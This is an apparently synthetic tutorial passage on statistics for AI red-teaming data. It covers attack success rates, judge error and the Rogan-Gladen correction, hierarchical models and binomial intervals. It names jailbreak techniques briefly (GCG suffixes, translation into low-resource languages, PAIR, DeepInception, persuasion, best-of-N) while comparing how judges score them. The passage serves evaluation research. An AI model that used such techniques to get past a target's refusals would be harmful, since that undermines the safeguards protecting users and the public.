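# Hierarchical statistical models for small, noisy AI red-teaming data

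## What red-team data look like and what an attack success rate measures

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), the name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and the practice spread from there to cybersecurity and business. With language models, the attacker usually writes prompts to try to get a response that the model would normally refuse to give. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak.

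Red teams have traditionally described weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a move toward numbers, above all the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the percentage of attacks that worked. There are often few data behind that percentage. They come in groups of similar prompts, and they depend on who scored them. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, are statistical methods for such data. They estimate a rate for each group using data from the other groups as well as its own.

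### How one record arises

Each record starts from a goal, a harmful request such as asking for help building a phishing website. A person or program turns the goal into an attacking prompt, for example by setting it inside a role-play, or uses it unchanged. The system under attack, called the target model, then generates a response. An attempt is one response to one attacking prompt. A person (a rater) or an automated scorer (a judge) decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written criteria. In automated red teaming, models can fill every role. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists an attack model, a target model and a judge model as the usual components.

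Each row in the data file contains the goal, the prompt, the response, the scorer and a 1 or a 0. A thorough file also includes the target's settings, such as its system prompt and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated red teaming, organised this sequence into three steps (write the test cases, generate the responses, classify them) and stated the ASR as a formula. For a harmful behaviour $y$, a red-teaming method $g$ and a target model $f$,

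$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts that method $g$ produced to elicit $y$, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's response, with a length of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The ASR is the average of these ones and zeros. The formula assumes greedy decoding, in which the target always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one response. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing $T$ alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when older phrase-matching rules were used for scoring, and they fixed $T$ at 512.

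Researchers first used the attack success rate (ASR) for small perturbations that fool neural networks, and the jailbreak community later adopted it, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the report on a benchmark from an AI industry consortium. It suited the claims people wanted to make, such as which system is more vulnerable or whether a fix worked. It also suited large comparisons, where a table has room for about one number per cell. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers and replaced them with one, which they ran on 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), 66 use an ASR. Maple and colleagues list its weaknesses but keep it because it is familiar, easy to interpret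 and comparable with earlier work.

Attack success rates from different studies are only partly comparable, however, because studies use different denominators. HarmBench's formula divides by prompts, and Maple and colleagues divide by responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) divides by goals and counts a goal as met if any response to it passes. Chouldechova and colleagues consider this last meaning the real one and for that reason call the term "attack success rate" misleading. Suppose a red team pursues ten goals with five attempts at each, and four of the goals yield one success apiece. The attack success rate is 8% by attempts and 40% by goals, so a study has to state which of the two it counts.

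An attack success rate also includes unsafe responses that the model would have given without the attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, 18.65% of responses to attack prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.08% of responses to the same requests in their plain form.

### Where the variation comes from

Maple and colleagues write that every element of a jailbreak pipeline, from the choice of attacks to the human annotators, adds variance to the result. Four of these elements matter most for the statistical analysis.

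An attack family is a group of prompts that share a strategy or topic and so tend to succeed or fail together. Success rates can differ widely between families. Averaged over the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and "wrappers and schemas" 32.8%. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and two kinds of perturbation were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. An average over all prompts therefore depends on how many the study included from each family.

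Prompts within a group also differ, and an average can hide this. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 responses per request under each of 49 generation settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but individual requests' chances of success changed. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from a practically zero chance to slightly above zero.

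A model's response to the same request can also vary from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, 5% to 12% of requests changed verdict across five seeds. Larsen attributes this to hardware effects in the arithmetic and to noise in the judge. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and this source of variation may matter less for stronger ones. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which studied general benchmarks without any attacks, reports that variation between repeated responses fell as models became more capable, while differences between judges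 remained substantial for all models.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that judges were also the largest source of variance in a safety benchmark. Three judge models scored 141 prompt-response pairs, and Messing split the variance of the average score by source. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8%, their disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and differences among items within a hazard category for 20.8%. The judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing dropped, so no single judge was responsible.

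In that analysis, the wording of the judge's instructions had almost no effect of its own (under 0.5%), though a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges more than others. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that switching among twelve versions of a judge prompt shifted the measured harmful rate by up to 24.2 percentage points on one judge model. The results probably differ because Messing allowed only rewordings that kept the rubric and the answer format, whereas the twelve versions differed in structure.

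### Nested and crossed data

How far an analyst can pull these sources apart depends on the layout of the study. Prompts are nested in families when each prompt belongs to one family only. Raters and prompts are crossed when every rater scores every prompt. This small invented table has both arrangements, with one response per prompt:

| Attack family | Prompt | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
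| Role-play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ASR is 50% by Rater 1's marks, 75% by Rater 2's and 25% by Rater 3's. All three read the same four responses, so the differences come from the raters. Role-play was marked a success five times out of six and encoding once out of six, but the two strategies have no prompt in common, so the effect of strategy can't be separated from the chance choice of two prompts for each. Fixing that would take more prompts rather than more raters. The table's twelve marks also cover only four responses, so they carry less information than marks from twelve separate attempts would.

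Real studies combine nested and crossed layouts. The MLCommons benchmark nests 24 seed prompts (the harmful requests in their plain form) in each of 11 hazard categories and crosses them with models by sending every seed to all eight. That makes 192 plain responses per hazard, so the lowest published rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, corresponds to three responses. For the human labels, nine reviewers scored the same 40 responses, which is a crossed design, and a single reviewer labelled the other 819. For those 819, we cannot tell whether a high rate of harmful labels reflects a strict reviewer or harmful responses.

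### These prompts, or prompts like these

An attack success rate (ASR) can describe how the model did on the prompts tested, or it can estimate how the model would do on further prompts of the same kind. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with a clinical trial. If 65% of the treated patients survived three years, that figure describes those patients, but a doctor wants to know how the next ones will do. For further prompts, they define the estimand (the quantity a study is trying to estimate) as the probability of success on a goal drawn from a stated distribution of goals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, likewise treats the observed ASR as an estimate of that probability. NIST's *New Report* (2026) uses the corresponding terms "benchmark accuracy" for the tested prompts and "generalized accuracy" for further ones.

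The second answer is less certain, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let a study try $n$ prompts once each, let prompt $i$ succeed with probability $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. If the team runs the same prompts again, only the randomness of the responses can change the rate, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

If the team draws new prompts from a source with the same mix of probabilities, the variance increases by $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)/n$, which reflects the spread among prompts, to a total of $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$. Suppose that ten of 20 prompts always succeed and ten never do. Rerunning the same prompts always gives 50%. Twenty new prompts might include eight that always succeed, or thirteen, so the rate varies with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Under strict greedy decoding, every prompt either always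 succeeds or always fails. HarmBench's assumption therefore removes the sampling error from rerunning the same prompts but leaves all of it when new prompts are drawn.

In 1973 Clark described a mistake in psychology called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which a researcher tests a few particular words or sentences and draws a conclusion about language at large, with error bars that apply only to the items tested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the idea to language model evaluation. The remedy is to treat the items as random effects, meaning draws from a population. Whether to do so depends on the claim. Messing treats items as random because the conclusions should reach beyond them, and judges as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to all possible judges.

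Statistical analysis cannot turn a hand-picked set of prompts into a random sample. Maple and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least two of 12 screening models had answered it unsafely, favoured those that most of the models had handled safely, and had two people choose the ones that were short, direct and easy to transform. They also tuned the attacks for a high success rate on a few development prompts. They state that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard. An interval for "further prompts of the same kind" would therefore apply only to prompts that had passed the same selection, a narrower claim than most readers would infer.

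### A worked dataset

The later calculations use an invented example in which a red team tests one model with six attack families. Each family has 20 different prompts, and the team tries each prompt once.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Successes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| ASR | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

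The headline figure would be an ASR of 20%, which describes family D and no other.

The example assumes that all prompts within a family have the same chance of success, which cannot be tested with one try per prompt. Family F could consist of 20 prompts that each work half the time, or of ten that always work and ten that never do, and the two cases would look identical. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that, in general, a single response per prompt confounds the effect of the prompt with the randomness of sampling. If prompts within a family do not vary, rerunning the old prompts and writing new ones for the same family carry equal uncertainty. Predicting the success rate of a seventh family is more uncertain because families do vary, and the prediction would rest on six rates that range from 0% to 50%.

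Estimates from so few attempts need a range around them. One of the two kinds is the 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that would produce a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The 95% is not the probability that the interval from any single study contains the true value.

The other kind, the credible interval, comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each possible value is before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior, so it contains the quantity with 95% probability, given the model, the prior and the data.

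Family F had ten successes in 20 attempts. With a flat prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, the 95% credible interval runs from about 30% to 70%, and a standard confidence interval covers almost the same range. An analyst who expected most attacks to fail would use a prior that favours low success rates, which would lower the credible interval but leave the confidence interval unchanged. In a hierarchical model, the prior for family F comes largely from the data on the other five families.

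## How jailbreak papers report success, and what scoring the same responses again shows

An interval around family F's ten successes assumes that the rater or judge scored all ten correctly. Researchers can check this by scoring saved responses again in a different way. The prompts and responses stay the same, so any change in the ASR comes from the scoring.

### What papers count as a success

In June 2025 Wan and colleagues searched the main publication venues for language processing, human-computer interaction and AI. They found 433 papers, of which 76 met their criteria for red teaming of text-based models. Most of the 76 report an attack success rate (ASR), but only five wrote their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the scoring model (a few papers did both). In 23 papers, there was no definition at all.

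If a paper doesn't define success, the judge's built-in criterion determines what counts. Specialised classifiers scored responses in 39 of the papers, general language models in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and human raters in 13, often in combination. These methods measure different things. A phrase list only checks that the response contains no wording such as "I cannot". A classifier applies the harm categories it learned in training. Some language model judges receive little more than a request for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while others receive long lists of rules.

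The survey covers academic papers that call their work red teaming, so it may miss industry reports and jailbreak studies that use other terms.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice of judge matters. They gave 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused list, to two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack was GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search to the end of the request. Wan labelled all 1,040 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts and found 48 successes. Eight judges scored the same responses:

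| Scorer | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
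| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes and therefore largely determine the ASR.

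A judge can also get the right total while misclassifying some responses. GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale flagged 48 responses, as many as Wan did, but Wan had not flagged 16 of them. Its total also depended on the cutoff. The 4.6% in the table counts ratings of 3 or more. Counting only the maximum rating, as some papers do, lowers the ASR to 1.3%.

The human labels show little difference in vulnerability between Llama-2 and Llama-3, and six of the eight judges give the models scores within one point of each other. The other two judges give opposite results. Llama-2 looks more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3 with the HarmBench classifier, and less than half as vulnerable with OpenAI Moderation. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

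Both gaps come from particular topics. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and in 14 of those 16 the model had answered a request for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which scores the response without the request, flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that Wan had labelled failures. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A study with many prompts on one topic would repeat the same scoring error across them. This is a form of clustering, and adding more prompts of the same kind cannot fix it.

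Rankings were more consistent across judges when the difference between attacks was large. Wan and colleagues also ran an attack that alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's under every judge.

The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion for success after a pilot round. A response about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it offered steps toward the goal, even steps that would not work. A fake news response had to be plausibly harmful, so an obvious joke did not count. With only 48 successes, a second rater using a slightly different rule could have changed every error count in the table. The target models are old and small, and GPT-4o was the only general language model among the judges, so the error counts may not apply to current judges.

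### Keyword matching against a rubric

Nguyen and colleagues found much larger differences between judges. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any response without a listed refusal phrase. A classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers gave each response a risk score. The third judge was the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed the written rubric of StrongREJECT, an earlier jailbreak benchmark. It recorded whether the response was a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$) and rated how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it was from 1 to 5. The score is

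$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and a response succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

The rates below count goals, with 150 cases per attack (50 requests on each of three models):

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages (translate the request into Zulu, Hmong and others) | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
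| Rewriting (the target model rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search over prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation into low-resource languages ranks first under keyword scoring but last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, which is clearly wrong because they don't help with the request.

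It is harder to tell how often DeepInception succeeded, because the classifier found no successes, the rubric judge found 56, and nobody labelled the responses by hand. Keyword matching is also not always the most lenient method. On Vicuna, the persuasion attack scored 92% by keywords and 100% by the rubric, presumably because some helpful answers also contained a phrase from the refusal list.

A second experiment changed the number of responses each attack could use. In the main comparison on Vicuna, rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each and reached 64% by the rubric, while DeepInception had one response per goal and reached 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change gave rewriting fewer starting points as well as fewer responses, so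 the reversal cannot be attributed to the response budget alone.

They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 with no attack, 100 times each. Judged by keywords, every request succeeded at least once. The share of requests that did so was 80% by the classifier, 50% by the rubric judge, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. Some responses that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request.

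Nguyen and colleagues make no claims of statistical significance because they ran the full experiment only once. A rate near 50% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 points, so luck in the choice of requests probably does not explain gaps of 32 and 50 points. The variation between complete runs is unknown. The Qwen model used as the rubric judge also wrote prompts for the persuasion attack and guided PAIR's search, so the judge is not independent of the attacks.

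### How judge error changes the rate

A short formula gives the effect of a judge's errors on the ASR. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the responses and contribute $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ to the ASR. Failures make up the rest and contribute $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. On average, then,

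$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

When no attack works, the measured ASR equals the judge's FPR. False positives matter most for models that attacks rarely break. In Wan's data, with 992 failed attacks and 48 successful ones, each extra percentage point of FPR adds about ten false successes, which would offset the judge missing a fifth of the real ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$ and too low when it is above. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, that threshold is 50%.

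Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge correctly scores about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's responses, compared with 76% and 16% on the second's. Most of the judge's mistakes are therefore false positives on the first system and missed successes on the second.

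In Wan's counts, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 successes (77%) but only 10 of Llama-3's 26 (38%). Chouldechova and colleagues also cite an older jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting judge error separately for each target model and each attack.

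The formula applies to single responses. If a goal counts as met when any one of $K$ responses passes, the chance of a false positive rises with $K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one false positive as $1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^K$ if errors are independent. With an FPR of 1% and 50 responses per goal, about 39.5% of goals would count as met even if no response succeeded. Real errors tend to recur on the same goals, as they did with the refusals that mentioned bombs, so the chance would usually rise more slowly. An attack allowed many responses per goal still gains more from a lenient judge than an attack allowed only one.

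### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic estimator of prevalence under measurement error. The same problem arises when estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

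Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% produced the worked dataset's 24 successes in 120 attempts. The corrected rate is $(0.20-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)=12.5\%$, or 15 real successes. On average, the judge would correctly label 13.5 of these as successes and mislabel 10.5 of the 105 failures, for a total of 24. The corrected rate depends heavily on the FPR. It is about 18% if the FPR is 5%, and about 7% if the FPR is 15%.

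Small groups cause trouble. Applied to each attack family separately, the correction gives:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ASR | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Corrected ASR | −12.5% | −6.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

Two of the six corrected rates are negative, although a true rate can't be. Replacing them with zero would raise the average from 12.5% to 15.6% and so undo part of the correction.

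The correction also adds uncertainty, because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a sample of responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ scored responses, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, it is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

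With 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, and the 120 attempts treated as independent, the corrected 95% interval for the worked dataset runs from about 0% to 25%. The usual interval around the raw 20% runs from 13% to 27%, which is much narrower and just misses the corrected value. At low success rates, most of the labelling uncertainty comes from the FPR, so labelling more failures reduces it more than labelling more successes. For this judge and this ASR, the rule Lee and colleagues derive assigns about four labelled failures to every labelled success.

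Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of interval in a simulation with 1,000 responses, 200 labels and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. They ran it 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

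### Multiplying by precision

Two judge-validation studies from 2026 propose a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are real successes). The product, $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$, is the share of all responses that are flagged and are real successes. This removes the false positives but leaves out the successes the judge missed.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority decided. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 45% of the responses were real successes, and the remaining columns follow from that:

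| Judge | Precision | TPR | FPR | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few successes, but does almost nothing for the two Qwen models. Gao acknowledges that this method does not fix low recall. The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the 45% in principle, but it divides by TPR − FPR, which is about 0.05 for Qwen2.5-3B, so one more flagged response out of 596 would move the corrected rate by about three points.

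These results probably overstate how well the HarmBench classifier performs, since they come from the set built to validate it. The other three judges are small general models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges could miss far less.

Precision also depends on how common successes are. In the worked example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of only 56%, because most attempts fail. If the team had measured precision on a labelled set that was half successes, it would have found 90% and adjusted the ASR to 18% instead of the correct 12.5%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the success rate differs between the labelled set and the study, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

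Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) carried out the larger of the two validation studies, *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and screened the responses with a version of the StrongREJECT judge. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.

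They then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, close to chance. At 50% accuracy on a balanced set, TPR equals FPR, and the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by zero. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

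Schwinn and colleagues also multiplied each attack's ASR by precision. In one comparison, this moved "best-of-N" from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N samples many slightly altered prompts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. The drop is consistent with false positives accumulating over many attempts, since each attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

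The coin-flip figure describes judges' accuracy on responses that are hard to score, which is where the judges differed in Wan's experiment. It does not extend to all responses, because one judge had already scored every harmless response in the study as harmful, and the study left out the ordinary refusals that make up most red-team data. The study also cannot measure how many successes StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it did not flag.

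*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better figures on two sets made without such a filter. Mu compared six judging methods on 400 responses that included refusals and on 330 that did not. The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. The work that introduced JADES also introduced the set of 400, but JADES did best on the other set too.

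Even error rates this low matter when successes are rare. If 5% of the attempts in a study truly succeeded and JADES had the same error rates as on the 400 responses, it would report an ASR of about 10%, and more than half of the successes it counted would be false.

### Error rates from other data

The accuracy of a correction depends on the TPR and FPR used in it, and these can change with the model, the attack and the topic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure these rates on one model and reuse them for another. In a test on biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR − FPR of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler reports that in one subject a shared correction ranked the better model lower, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In simulations where the rates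 differed greatly between models, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one.

The same thing happens with Wan's counts. If we correct the HarmBench classifier's scores using error rates pooled across both models (a true positive rate of 56% and a false positive rate of 0.6%), Llama-2's attack success rate rises from 4.4% to 6.9% and Llama-3's from 1.9% to 2.4%. The gap grows from 2.5 points to 4.5, although Llama-3's rate is slightly higher in the human labels. Using each model's own error rates would remove the false gap, but those rates would be estimated from only 22 and 26 labelled successes.

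The MLCommons benchmark shows how far error rates can shift between a validation set and a full study. Maple and colleagues report that in validation their judge, an ensemble of models, passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with that FPR should produce an ASR of at least 37.9% on average, yet the benchmark's rate for attack prompts was 18.65%. The validation error rates therefore cannot hold for the full benchmark, probably because the labelled responses were harder to score. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise estimates. They consider the judge stable enough for grading models relative to one another, since using a shared reference cancels part of the error common to all models. It would not cancel errors that differ from model to model.

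Human labels contain errors too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a blind second review of 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers changed 18 of the human labels. The paper also gives 95% intervals for the error rates in each domain. The review was careful, but a review limited to disagreements can only change labels to match the judge's, and it cannot find responses that the judge and the first rater both got wrong.

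### Putting judge error into the model

Collecting more attempts does not solve any of this. If the team behind the worked dataset ran 1,200 attempts and the judge flagged 240, the usual 95% interval would shrink to between about 18% and 22%. But if the judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the true rate would still be 12.5%, and the narrower interval would exclude it more strongly.

The remedy is to include the judge in the statistical model. If family $k$ has a true success rate $\theta_k$ and $n_k$ attempts, the number of flagged responses $y_k$ follows

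$$y_k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}\big(n_k,\ \mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\theta_k\big)$$

The analyst then estimates the TPR and FPR together with the success rates, using the human-labelled responses. Each $\theta_k$ stays between 0 and 1, so no family gets a negative rate, and uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the intervals for all six. With an FPR of 10%, the judge would flag none of 20 failures only about 12% of the time, so family A's score of zero suggests that the true FPR may be lower, at least for that family. Bayesian models of graders extend this approach by letting the error rates differ between graders or kinds of response.

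## Why the usual error bars fail on small, clustered samples

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate (ASR) would depend partly on luck. The usual formula for error bars assumes a large sample and independent attempts, and red-team data often violate both assumptions.

### The textbook interval

Suppose that $x$ of $n$ independent attempts succeed and that each had the same probability of success $\theta$. One attempt, scored 0 or 1, has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, so the observed rate $\hat p=x/n$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, which puts 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Since $\theta$ is unknown, the textbook method substitutes $\hat p$:

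$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This is the Wald interval. The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much $\hat p$ would vary if the team repeated the study.

Substituting $\hat p$ for $\theta$ makes the formula unreliable when successes are rare. Family A in the worked dataset had no successes in 20 attempts, so the formula gives 0% ± 0%, as if the attack could never work. Family B had one success, and its interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower limit is negative whenever there are one to three successes in 20 attempts.

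The Wald interval can also fail when it looks reasonable. A method's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives exact calculations showing that the Wald interval's coverage rises and falls erratically as the number of attempts increases. For a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 attempts but 91.9% with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, it is 94.5% with 591 attempts and 79.2% with 592. These jumps occur because the number of successes must be a whole number. At 592 attempts, the interval around a single success ends just short of 0.5%, so it misses the true rate in the roughly 15% of studies that would have exactly one success.

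Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under that rule, even in very large samples.

### The Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, leaves $\theta$ in the standard error. It contains every value of $\theta$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from that same $\theta$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z=1.96$, gives

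$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

For family B, the centre is $(1+1.92)/(20+3.84)$, or 12.3%, and the half-width is 11.4 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

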